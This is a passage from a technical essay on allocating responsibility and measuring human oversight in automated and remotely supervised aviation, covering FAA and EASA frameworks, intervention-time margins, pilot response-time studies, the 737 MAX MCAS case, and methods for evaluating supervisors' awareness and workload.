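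A landing that a supervisor can abort but not fly is a more serious mismatch, because many people who oversee aircraft from the ground are in this position. Under the FAA's definitions, supervised automation must enable the pilot to perform the task, while autonomous automation runs without supervision. A supervisor who must watch the landing but can only abort it fits neither definition. EASA's Level 2 covers this supervisor if an abort command counts as an override.

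The FAA's advice to split tasks offers a solution. Deciding whether to continue the landing is one task, and its automation is supervised because the supervisor can make that decision. Flying the aircraft down is a separate, autonomous task. Splitting the landing this way makes it clear that the software must fly well in all conditions without human help, which a single Level 2 label could easily obscure. An applicant who wants approval from both agencies should write down each person's monitoring duties and commands before working out the labels.

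### A tool or a teammate

Issue 02 calls everything at Level 2 "human-AI teaming". EASA's first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, use the same label, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The term seems to have narrowed in Proposed Issue 03, since the essay applies it only to 2B.

The FAA objects to this vocabulary. It writes in its framework that "Automation is a tool, not a person" and advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give people a false idea of what a system can do. This worry is plausible, because people expect a human colleague to speak up when unsure and to notice problems outside their assigned job. A landing-site detector does neither unless an engineer has designed it to. However, the FAA cites no experiment showing that the wording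 changes how pilots behave, and it calls one of the four categories "assistive", which is close to the discouraged word "assistant".

EASA distinguishes collaboration from simpler help because a person and a system that adjust a plan together need more from the designer, who has to provide two-way communication and keep the person's understanding of the situation and the system's data consistent. A designer who thinks of the system only as a tool might leave those features out. EASA still holds the user, not the software, accountable throughout Level 2.

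EASA and the FAA therefore disagree more about terminology than about who is in charge. The wording still matters when an applicant assigns tasks, because "the human-AI team decides" does not identify who makes the decision. Applicants can build in the communication that EASA wants and still call the system a tool, as the FAA advises.

### Manufacturer, operator and supervisor

When software carries out a task, at least three parties could be accountable for the result. In their paper for ASTM's AC377 group on autonomy, Blanks and colleagues start from the view that only people, or organisations of people, can be accountable, and then tentatively divide the work.

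The *manufacturer* defines the limits of what the software can do. It must also make the software configurable enough to follow each operator's procedures, and provide some transparency about how the software makes decisions and how changes to the settings affect those decisions.

The *operator* buys, configures and maintains the system and writes the procedures for using it. The operator delegates authority to the software through a document that a regulator approves, but remains accountable for what the software does.

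A *supervisor* who is also the pilot in command keeps command even when software does all the flying. Blanks and colleagues separate *control authority*, the power to steer the aircraft, from *command authority*, which includes the power to break a rule in an emergency. They suggest that operators could write some emergency deviations in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. The operator would then have authority over those actions, though not during the emergency itself.

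Holding the operator accountable is fair only if the manufacturer tells the operator how the aircraft will behave. If a software update makes a cargo aircraft more likely to fly near thunderstorms and the manufacturer does not mention the change, the operator would have to answer for a choice it did not know about.

Changing a procedure also becomes harder. Today an airline can send its pilots a notice, but if the procedure is in the software, the manufacturer has to write, test and release an update. Blanks and colleagues ask how the manufacturer could do this quickly enough after a safety concern, and have no answer yet. An operator could ground the aircraft or restrict its routes in the meantime, so it needs the right to do so without the manufacturer's consent.

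The FAA also requires one *system integrator* to take responsibility for the entire system, including ground control stations and services from other companies. Otherwise, if a supervisor's command is lost between the control station and the aircraft, the station's supplier and the network company can each blame the other. A company that modifies the system can take over the original manufacturer's responsibility.

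### The roles in Part 108

The proposed Part 108 shows how a regulator might assign these roles. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August, and it has drawn more than a million comments. In January 2026 the agency reopened the comment period for two subjects, right of way and the devices aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July, as Ryan reports, so the roles could still change.

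Under the FAA's proposal, the operations supervisor's duties would include making sure that flights meet the rules and staff are properly trained, according to the agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Flight coordinators would have to intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. The fact sheet lists both positions under operators with certificates, which the FAA would require for higher-risk flights. NAAA, the US association for agricultural aviation, reads the proposal as requiring both positions for operators with simpler permits too. Recreational flyers would not need an operations supervisor, according to Pilot Institute.

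Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the make and model instead of a pilot certificate, and five hours every 12 months to stay current. The manufacturer's manual would state how many aircraft one coordinator may handle, and the FAA would judge proposals for flying several drones case by case. Operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage, have procedures for losing contact, and record who was assigned to each flight. An investigator could use that record to identify the person on duty, but would still have to find out what that person could have done.

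Under a principle called *simplified user interaction*, the aircraft would keep itself stable in normal and abnormal conditions, and the coordinator would have limited access to its controls. The coordinator would have a general duty to intervene but could give only the commands that the manufacturer chose to provide. An assessor should compare that duty with the available commands before accepting the coordinator as a safeguard.

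Part 108 would also give people outside the drone company some responsibility for avoiding collisions. Drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their positions, and to all crewed aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded places. Elsewhere, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their positions would have to yield to drones. A helicopter pilot flying low over farmland could then be legally required to avoid a small drone that doesn't show up on any of the helicopter's instruments. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

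### An allocation table for an invented cargo fleet

This example uses an invented company that flies twelve single-engine cargo aeroplanes between regional airports, each carrying a tonne of freight and nobody aboard. Three supervisors on the ground oversee four aircraft each. They choose commands from a menu, such as a new route, height or heading, and have no joystick. An operations manager approves the routes and emergency plans, and the manufacturer's chief engineer approves the flight software. A learned detector on each aircraft uses a camera to check whether a landing site is clear. The aeroplanes are too heavy for Part 108, which has a limit of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) including the load.

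| Task | Who decides, and when | Who can override | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route change | The supervisor, in flight, from routes that the software proposes | Air traffic control | Refusing the new route by radio |
| Avoiding traffic | The chief engineer, before approval, by setting the rules for the avoidance software | The supervisor, until a manoeuvre starts; then nobody | A new height or heading |
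| Engine failure | The chief engineer, before approval, by fixing the glide speed and restart sequence | The supervisor | A command to stop or repeat the restart |
| Lost link | The operations manager, before take-off, by loading an emergency plan | Nobody until the link returns | None |
| Landing-site choice | The operations manager, before take-off, by approving and ranking the sites that the software may use | The supervisor | Selecting another approved site on the map |

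Only people appear in the "who decides" column, although software carries out most of the actions. This follows the FAA's advice and prevents the company from naming "the system" as the owner of a task. The company has openly given up the supervisor's last-moment override for avoiding traffic, and the chief engineer answers for the manoeuvre.

In FAA terms, the automation for route changes is assistive, because the supervisor decides whether to make the changes the software proposes. The avoidance manoeuvre is autonomous once it has started. The engine-failure task needs to be split, like the landing, because the supervisor can stop a restart but cannot glide the aircraft by hand.

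The landing-site function changes category if the link fails during a flight. While the link works, the supervisor can monitor the software's choice and pick another site, so the function is supervised (Level 2 in Europe). When the link fails, nobody can do either, and the same software becomes autonomous (Level 3B). It would stay at Level 3B even if an independent system monitored it in the supervisor's place, which the essay on Proposed Issue 03 calls *delegated oversight*. Any function that must keep working when the link is lost therefore has to be good enough to work alone, and the company cannot justify a weaker detector by saying that a supervisor is usually watching.

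Failures can also happen together. If the engine drives the generator that powers the radio, an engine failure may cut the link as well. The emergency plan for a lost link might be to continue to the destination, which the aircraft can't do without engine power, so the operations manager has to specify whether the plan for a lost link or the plan for an engine failure takes priority.

The company can look for such cases systematically. The link is either working or lost, and the engine is either running or stopped, which gives four states. Five tasks in four states make 20 combinations. Four, such as handling a lost link while the link works, cannot occur. The other 16 each need an entry, and the table above covers only the simplest of them.

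### Tasks without an owner and duties without controls

Tasks without an owner often fall between the responsibilities of two organisations. Suppose a builder puts houses on one of the fleet's emergency landing fields. The operations manager approved the field a year ago, a mapping company supplied the survey, and the manufacturer's detector would pick up the houses only as the aircraft approached. Unless someone is assigned to recheck the list of approved fields, the field stays on it. A shift change creates a similar gap if the outgoing supervisor leaves during an engine restart and the incoming one assumes that the restart has finished.

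The opposite error is to give someone a duty without any way to carry it out. For example, the cargo company's manual might contain the sentence "The supervisor is responsible for separation from other aircraft at all times." But the supervisor has no command that works during an avoidance manoeuvre or a lost link, so responsibility would exceed ability in both situations, contrary to Flemisch's rule. This mistake is tempting because adding a sentence to a manual is much easier than adding a command to an aircraft.

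An assessor can look for both errors on paper. Let $D(t,s)$ be the set of people who have the duty for task $t$ in state $s$, and let $C(p,t,s)$ be the set of commands and advance settings with which person $p$ can affect that task in that state. Then for every combination that can occur:

$$|D(t,s)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C(p,t,s) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for the person } p \text{ in } D(t,s).$$

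The first condition identifies tasks with no owner and tasks with two owners who might send conflicting commands. The second identifies tasks whose owner has no means of controlling them. Settings made in advance count as controls because the operations manager's emergency plan determines how a lost link is handled, even though the manager cannot change the plan after the link is lost. An allocation would still pass if the owner's command arrived too late or made things worse, so the check can rule out an allocation but cannot show that one is adequate.

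The manual's sentence fails the second condition. The company could replace it with two duties that match the table. The supervisor would keep aircraft apart by route, height and heading while the link works and until the avoidance software starts a manoeuvre. The chief engineer would be accountable for that manoeuvre, and for all traffic avoidance while the link is down.

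## Checking that the person has time to act

The cargo fleet's supervisors have a duty to keep their aircraft away from others, and a menu of commands for doing so. But a command that arrives too late is useless, and an allocation table doesn't record how much time a supervisor has. Assessors can check this by calculating the *intervention margin* for a hazard, which is the time available before harm becomes unavoidable minus the time a human intervention needs to take effect. If the margin is negative, the supervisor is not a safeguard against that hazard, however alert and well trained they are.

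### Deriving the intervention margin

Suppose the sensors on one of the cargo aeroplanes pick up a light aircraft on a converging course. The data has to reach the ground (the downlink), and the ground station has to raise an alert. The supervisor then has to notice the alert, decide what to do and enter a command. The command travels back to the aeroplane (the uplink), which takes a moment to respond. If $T$ is the time available, the margin is

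$$M = T - (d_{\text{down}} + d_{\text{alert}} + h_{\text{notice}} + h_{\text{decide}} + h_{\text{act}} + d_{\text{up}} + d_{\text{aircraft}})$$

where $d$ stands for delays in the equipment and $h$ for time that the person takes. Some systems work out the alert on board and then send it down, which changes the order of the terms but not their sum.

| Term | What it covers | How an assessor could measure it |
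|---|---|---|
| Time available | From the first detection to the last moment when action helps | Simulated encounters, with sensor ranges from flight tests |
| Downlink and uplink | From sending a message to receiving it | Synchronised clocks at both ends |
| Alerting | From receiving the data to showing the alert, including any wait to confirm the detection | Bench tests with recorded data |
| Noticing | From the alert to the person's first look or acknowledgement | Eye tracking or a button press in a simulator |
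| Deciding | Until the person starts to enter a command, including any talk with air traffic control | Simulator logs and voice recordings |
| Acting | Until the person sends the command | Simulator logs |
| Aircraft response | From receiving the command to changing the flight path | Flight tests |

The available time depends mostly on the range of the sensors and how fast the two aircraft approach each other. For a head-on encounter it is roughly $T = (R - S)/v$, where $R$ is the detection range, $S$ the separation to be kept and $v$ the closing speed. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested a small radar with a range of 3.5 nautical miles and, in one condition, a required separation of 2,200 feet. With these values, the formula gives about 42 seconds if a drone at 100 knots meets an aircraft at 170 knots, and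 about 71 seconds if their speeds are 60 and 100 knots.

This $T$ ends when the aircraft come too close, so the drone must complete its whole turn within $T$. If an assessor instead ends $T$ at the last moment when a turn could still begin, the aircraft response should include only the delay before the turn, or the time for the turn will be subtracted twice.

The three human terms are best measured together. Response times are skewed by a few very slow ones, so adding the medians of the separate steps usually underestimates the total time.

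### What the command link has to deliver

RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, has estimated that a one-way delay of 0.226 seconds is achievable through ground radio and 0.72 seconds through a geostationary satellite. About 0.24 seconds of the satellite delay is unavoidable, because the signal has to travel some 36,000 kilometres up to the satellite and the same distance back. These delays are small compared with a human response time of ten seconds or more. Outages and very late messages matter more, and they can't be seen in an average delay.

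ICAO's method for specifying communication performance, which standards bodies have adapted for command links, uses four quantities. The *transaction time* is the longest acceptable time for an exchange of messages. *Continuity* is the probability that an exchange, once started, finishes within that time. *Availability* is the probability that the link works when someone needs to start an exchange. *Integrity* concerns undetected errors.

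If a hypothetical link has an availability and a continuity of 0.999 each, an exchange succeeds in time with a probability of about 0.998, so about one in 500 fails. This holds only if outages are no more common in emergencies than at other times. They would be more common if steep turns blocked the antenna or engine failures cut the radio's power.

### Passing on the median and failing in practice

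Let $T$ be 25 seconds for the cargo aeroplane's encounter. The downlink takes 1 second, alerting 4, the uplink 1 and the aircraft's response 2, so the fixed delays come to 8 seconds. In simulator trials, the supervisors' median time from alert to command is 15 seconds. On these invented figures,

$$M = 25 - 8 - 15 = 2 \text{ seconds}$$

and the design passes. But half of all responses take longer than the median. The supervisor has 17 seconds, and the assessor needs to know how many responses take longer than that.

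A common model for response times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. With a median of 15 seconds and a spread of $\sigma = 0.5$, about two thirds of responses take between 9 and 25 seconds. If $H$ is the human time and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$P(H > 17) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(17/15)}{0.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.25) \approx 0.40.$$

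About 40% of responses come too late, although the design passed with a two-second margin based on the median. Using the mean would not have exposed the problem, because the mean is almost exactly 17 seconds and the margin would have been zero.

The requirement therefore has to limit the probability of a late response. If $F$ is the total of the fixed delays and $p_{\max}$ the largest acceptable probability, the test is

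$$P(H > T - F) \le p_{\max}.$$

For the same supervisors and equipment, stricter limits need much more time:

| Acceptable share of late responses | Time the person needs | Time available must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 s | 25 s |
| 5% | 34 s | 42 s |
| 1% | 48 s | 56 s |
| 0.1% | 70 s | 78 s |

The acceptable proportion of late responses depends on the consequences and on the other safeguards. Suppose an encounter that needs intervention occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, and a late response is catastrophic. If the supervisor were the only safeguard, keeping the rate of catastrophes to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour would require that no more than one response in a million be late, which no person could achieve. If an automatic fallback handled all but one in 10,000 of the late cases, one late response in 100 would be acceptable, provided the fallback works equally well in the encounters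 where people are slow.

A real assessment also has to let $T$ vary. Some intruders appear at long range and others turn towards the drone at the last moment, so the assessor needs to know what share of responses are late across a realistic mix of encounters.

### How fast remote pilots respond

NASA has measured these times for drones that must avoid other traffic. In a briefing to an FAA advisory committee, Shively and Fern (2016) listed the pilot's contribution to the separation timeline as a question to answer. The pilots in NASA's simulations used a *detect-and-avoid system*, which warns of traffic and can show which headings and heights to avoid. They had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft. This separation standard includes a large buffer, so a violation is serious but does not mean the aircraft collided.

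In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 drone pilots, with mostly military experience, control one, three or five simulated Reaper drones. Each 40-minute run included surveillance tasks and six scripted conflicts. Pilots had time to consult air traffic control after a caution alert, but had to manoeuvre immediately after a warning. In the radar study, 12 pilots each controlled one smaller drone. Both studies measured the time from the alert until the pilot uploaded the first avoiding manoeuvre. This includes the time people took to respond, but not the link delay or the time the aircraft needed to turn.

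| Set-up | Mean response to a caution | Mean response to a warning | Conflicts in which separation was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 15.7 s | 8.6 s | 0 of 86 |
| Three drones | 19.9 s | 10.1 s | 1 of 90 |
| Five drones | 19.2 s | 11.2 s | 2 of 89 |
| One drone, short-range radar | 12.3–12.6 s | 8.5 s | 2 of 184 |

When alerts came one at a time, the number of drones had little effect on response times. When two drones had conflicts at once, pilots usually dealt first with the one already selected on the screen. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the other drone's conflict, twice as long as when it was the only one. Sometimes they did not know about the second conflict until it became a warning. A company that tests its supervisors only with single alerts would miss this delay, which matters when a cargo supervisor has four aircraft near the same busy airport.

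Only one of the three losses in the multi-drone study came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot returned to course too soon, a mistake that no check on response time would catch.

In *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016), sixteen military pilots flew with four different displays. When the first alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss, 40 of 75 encounters (53%) ended in a loss of separation. Above 20 seconds, extra time made little difference. Most of the short-notice losses happened because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late, so they reflect the time available more than the pilots' skill.

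Display design mattered too. Pilots lost separation through their own actions in just under 20% of encounters when the display showed only traffic and alerts, compared with about 5% when coloured bands marked the headings and heights to avoid. Pilots also responded faster with the bands. Mueller and colleagues attributed a loss of separation to a slow response if the same manoeuvre would have worked earlier. They suggested that pilots might respond late because they spend too long watching a conflict develop or keep trying to reach a controller on a busy frequency.

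The second cause also appears in simulations of another system, cited in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026). The mean response time was about 17 seconds, including coordination with air traffic control, and aircraft sometimes lost separation because that coordination took too long. An applicant who left the controller out of the trials would record faster responses and overestimate the margin.

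An assessor cannot simply copy a number from these studies. Pilots in the radar study responded to cautions more than five seconds faster than in earlier NASA research, apparently because alerts became urgent so quickly. How quickly people respond therefore depends partly on how much time they have, and a result from one alerting system may not apply to another. In the multi-drone study, warnings came up to 25 seconds before a predicted loss. *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, by Bleakley and Sunil, describes a system that gives warnings 55 seconds before.

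The averages are probably optimistic as well. Participants in the radar study called their performance "as good as it gets" and expected long shifts, link delays and busier radio channels to slow them down in real operations. They also faced far more conflicts than they would in normal work, which gave them reason to stay ready.

Small trials provide even less evidence about rare, very slow responses. Zero losses in 86 conflicts is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 3.4% at 95% confidence, even if every conflict counts as an independent trial. An applicant would need about 300 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

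The choice of statistical model matters more when late responses must be rare. Mueller and colleagues found that a gamma distribution, another skewed curve, fitted their response times best. For the cargo example, a gamma distribution with the same median and relative spread gives 41% late responses, almost the same as the lognormal. But if only one response in 10,000 may be late, the person needs 70 seconds under the gamma model and 96 under the lognormal. Data from a dozen pilots are not enough to show which model is right, so the applicant should use the more cautious one or collect more data.

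### The response that Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX

Even two trained pilots in a cockpit, with no link delay, can run out of time. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

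*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure.

On that basis, Boeing classed the unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the original design, because one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. The whole safety argument for MCAS therefore depended on the assumption about the pilots.

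Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger it. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but did not get the other warnings that a false sensor reading produces.

The accident crews had those warnings as well. The captain's control column shook, as it does to warn of a stall, and the speed and height readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, the software then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few pushes. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The flight data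 suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight, but switched off the motor after several pushes and landed safely.

The three crews each responded differently, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The test pilots had only one problem to recognise, while the accident crews had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first. The word "immediately" also gave no figure to compare with the time available. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and noted that design, training and experience all affect how pilots respond, so slow reactions alone do not explain the crashes.

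The NTSB pointed out that FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to assume pilots would respond correctly, without giving clear direction on multiple alerts. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing and the makers of all other large airliners certified in the United States should reassess any case where they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert that might accompany the failure. Where needed, they should change the design, procedures or training. The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that show crews which action to take first, and then require those systems.

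In November 2020, before the 737 MAX returned to service, an FAA airworthiness directive required new software that compares both sensors and limits repeated pushes. The FAA's 2024 circular added the documentation of response times that Congress had called for. But the circular still lets a safety analysis assume the crew completes the action, and it sets no limit on the probability that the crew responds too late.

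### When the link is lost

*Lost link* is the loss of the data connection between an aircraft and the people supervising it. While the link is down, no command can get through, so the margin for human action is zero. Even a short break can make more responses late. If the link drops for five seconds just as the cargo aeroplane's alert is due, the supervisor has 12 seconds to respond instead of 17, and the share of late responses rises from 40% to about 67%.

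Outages also limit how many hazards a supervisor can respond to. If an aircraft is out of contact for 0.1% of its flying time, and hazards are equally likely at any moment, even a supervisor with perfect attention will be unable to respond to one hazard in 1,000. To meet a requirement stricter than this, the aircraft must be able to handle some hazards without help.

In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues describe how responsibility for keeping aircraft apart could shift as the time left to act shrinks. With one pilot per aircraft, air traffic control handles distant conflicts, the remote pilot handles closer ones, and the aircraft handles the closest. With several aircraft per pilot, the pilot may respond too slowly for the controller's instructions to work. The pilot then handles the distant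 conflicts with help from software, and software on the ground handles the closer ones. If the aircraft loses its link to the pilot, it must handle every conflict alone, however much time remains.

Sakakeeny and colleagues do not specify when relying on the remote pilot stops being safe. One way to set that point is to pass the task to the software as soon as the probability of a late response exceeds the limit. During an outage, people on the ground can still warn other pilots or ask controllers to move traffic, but this also takes time and helps less the closer the aircraft are.

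The operator must decide in advance how long the aircraft waits before treating a silent link as lost. With a one-second wait, brief dropouts will keep sending it off its route. During a thirty-second wait, nobody can command it, so traffic avoidance and other urgent functions must work without waiting for the timer.

The rest of the plan has to be loaded before take-off, when the operations manager still has time to think. It has to be predictable for controllers, who cannot ask the aircraft what it will do next. Bleakley and Sunil simulated lost link in the airspace around Rotterdam, with professional pilots and controllers. The drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, paid for the work. During an outage, the simulated drone could climb or descend automatically to avoid a collision. The controllers wanted it to return by itself to its approved lost-link height afterwards, because a drone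 at an unexpected height could cause further conflicts and give them more work. An emergency plan that lists only a route and a landing site would not cover what the drone does after avoiding a collision.

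## Measuring whether the person notices, understands and copes

A cargo supervisor who has 17 seconds to respond may still do nothing, either because the alert looks like recent false ones or because the software doesn't raise one. Response-time trials usually start from an alert, so they reveal little about whether a supervisor would notice a problem unaided, understand it and have attention to spare for it. Evaluators have other measures for these abilities, most of them borrowed from research on cockpits and control rooms.

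*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) applied several of these measures to the same six pilots, which makes the measures easy to compare. The pilots worked for Wing, a drone delivery company, and supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas. Wing's drones fly themselves, and the pilot's main command is to pause operations, which stops further takeoffs. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions, the first with about 30 drones in the air and the second with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96. In two of the six ten-minute blocks, crewed aircraft flew close to the drones. In the last block, the weather report became bad enough that the pilot should have paused operations.

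### Asking what the supervisor knows

The three levels of *situation awareness* are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. In the best-known test, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s, the evaluator freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers. A cargo supervisor might have to say which aircraft has the least fuel, whether it can still reach its alternate airfield, and which two aircraft will be closest together in two minutes.

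The score partly measures memory. Experienced supervisors may not memorise a number they can look up in a second, so a low score isn't always a bad sign. People can also guess from the questions what the evaluator considers important, and they start to prepare for them. Some evaluators avoid freezing the simulation by asking questions while it runs, but a question can prompt someone to look at a display they would otherwise have ignored.

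Adams and colleagues asked three questions in each block without stopping the simulation. The pilots answered 92.6% correctly in the first session and 96.3% in the second. Yet in the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused operations by the first question about it, more than two minutes after the weather changed. Three still had not paused by the next question, three and a half minutes later. They had apparently not noticed the new report.

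This didn't show in the overall score because two of the three questions asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status soon, and the right answer was nearly always no. A pilot who never noticed the weather and answered "no" every time would have got ten of those twelve questions right. In fairness, the researchers had replaced Wing's usual weather tools with text on a slide, and most pilots did better the second time. Even so, an evaluator should report scores separately for the moments that call for action.

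An easier method is to ask people to rate their own awareness. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) used a questionnaire called SART, in which pilots rate the demands on their attention ($D$), their supply of attention ($S$) and their understanding ($U$). The usual score is $U - (D - S)$. Pilots who have not heard that an airport is closed cannot lower their ratings to reflect that gap, so the score is closer to a measure of confidence than of awareness.

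### Workload

The most common workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They usually fill it in afterwards, and one rating for a whole hour can obscure a minute of very high workload. With shorter scales, people give a single rating every few minutes, which captures more of the peaks but interrupts their work.

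Adams and colleagues also estimated workload from sensors, including a chest strap, an eye tracker and arm bands. On their scale from 0 to 100, values from 20 to 59 are normal. They compared the estimates with the predictions of a computer model, which assumed that the workload $w$ of watching $n$ drones grows logarithmically:

$$w = a(1 + r \ln n)$$

where $a$ is the workload for one drone and $r$ was set at 0.5. Under this formula, going from 29 drones to 76 adds about 18% to the workload. If each drone added the same amount, the increase would be about 160%.

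| | 10 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The model predicted overload in every condition, but the sensor readings never came close to indicating it. An applicant who justified a staffing level with a workload model alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of three. Here the model erred on the cautious side by overestimating workload, but a model could also underestimate it.

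Adams and colleagues studied only six Wing pilots, whose drones needed almost nothing from them, so their claim to "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse is too strong. The results do show that the number of aircraft is a poor measure of workload when the aircraft are this automated. They also show that a comfortable workload is weak evidence of control, because the average workload estimate was about 30 in the block where most pilots at first missed the weather.

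### Where the supervisor looks

Eye trackers record what a person looked at, when, and for how long. When a crewed aircraft appeared in a part of the map that Wing's pilots had mostly ignored, they looked there three times as often as before. In the weather block, only 2–4% of their glances were at the weather display. That was more than in other blocks, but it helps explain how a change could go unnoticed. Neither the workload estimates nor the overall awareness scores would have shown how rarely the pilots looked at the display.

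Looking at information doesn't prove that a pilot understands it, however. During the second session's double encounter, the pilots spent over six times as long as before looking at the corner of the screen that lists aircraft details. Adams and colleagues interpret this as pilots gathering information to guide their next step. The pilots could also have been struggling to make sense of what they saw, and the eye-tracking data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

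### Catching the software's mistakes

To measure detection, an evaluator plants errors in the automation and counts how many the supervisor catches (the *hit rate*, $H$) and how often the supervisor intervenes when nothing is wrong (the *false-alarm rate*, $F$). Either number can mislead without the other. Suppose the landing-site detector on the cargo aeroplanes makes a serious mistake in one approach out of 1,000:

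| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Aborted landings per 1,000 | Share of aborts that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 95% | 2% | 21 | 5% |
| Supervisor B | 79% | 0.2% | 3 | 28% |

Supervisor A looks better on hits and B on false alarms. *Signal detection theory* combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Both supervisors have a $d'$ of about 3.7, so they are equally good at telling a bad approach from a good one. They differ only in how readily they intervene. Better displays can raise sensitivity, while a company can shift the readiness to intervene just by criticising people for unnecessary aborts.

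People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so an evaluator who plants ten in an hour will probably overestimate the share a supervisor would catch if errors occurred once a month.

Even an observer who never gets tired can miss errors. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Penn State researchers of a day of cookie deliveries, with five electric aircraft and 60 flights. One aircraft had a degraded battery, which simulated team members had to spot. No form of monitoring was perfect. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and busy members put off checks until it was too late. No humans took part, so boredom cannot explain the misses, and an applicant can't fix this kind of failure by hiring more attentive people.

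### Relying on the software the right amount

Evaluators also want to know whether supervisors trust the software as much as it deserves. Comparing the detector's accuracy with the supervisor's acceptance rate can't establish this alone. Both could be 98% even if the supervisor accepted every wrong choice and rejected only correct ones.

But if 20 of 1,000 landing sites are wrong, a supervisor who rejects exactly those 20 and one who rejects 20 at random both accept 98%, even though the second catches only 0.4 wrong sites on average. The evaluator therefore has to report both the share of correct choices that the supervisor accepts and the share of wrong ones that the supervisor rejects. Varying the conditions also helps. If the detector is known to be weak in low sun, a supervisor who understands it should check more carefully at dusk.

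When software adapts to its user, a detection rate measured with one supervisor's settings may not apply to another supervisor. Neogi and colleagues describe a project led by Collins Aerospace in which software learned when a pilot wanted warnings about position errors during landing. The learned settings stabilised after about 35 trials with a scripted pilot, but different starting values could lead to different final thresholds.

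### Why an evaluator still has to test interventions

These measures are all indirect, whereas in an intervention test the evaluator introduces a failure without warning and records whether the supervisor improved the outcome. Wing's pilots would have passed on workload and average awareness, but four of the six would have failed an intervention test that required them to pause within two minutes of the weather change.

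Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why somebody failed. A supervisor who missed a failing engine may have been overloaded, bored or misled by a display, and each problem has a different remedy. But a good questionnaire score is not a substitute for the test. Adams and colleagues left out the command to land a drone immediately, because pilots use it very rarely and the study was meant to isolate monitoring and the first response. An approval that relied on that command would need a separate trial of it.

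### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

The simplest estimate comes from research on robots, where it is known as *fan-out*. *Neglect time* ($NT$) is how long an aircraft can safely fly without attention. *Interaction time* ($IT$) is how long the supervisor needs to get it ready to be left alone again. While one aircraft flies unattended, the supervisor can deal with $NT/IT$ others. Counting the first aircraft as well gives

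$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

With a neglect time of 180 seconds and an interaction time of 30, the answer is seven. But supervisors often have to wait in the middle of an interaction, for example for a controller to reply. If they cannot safely turn to another aircraft meanwhile, the waiting time ($WT$) counts too:

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1 = \frac{180}{30 + 30} + 1 = 4.$$

Thirty seconds of waiting per interaction has cut the fleet almost in half.

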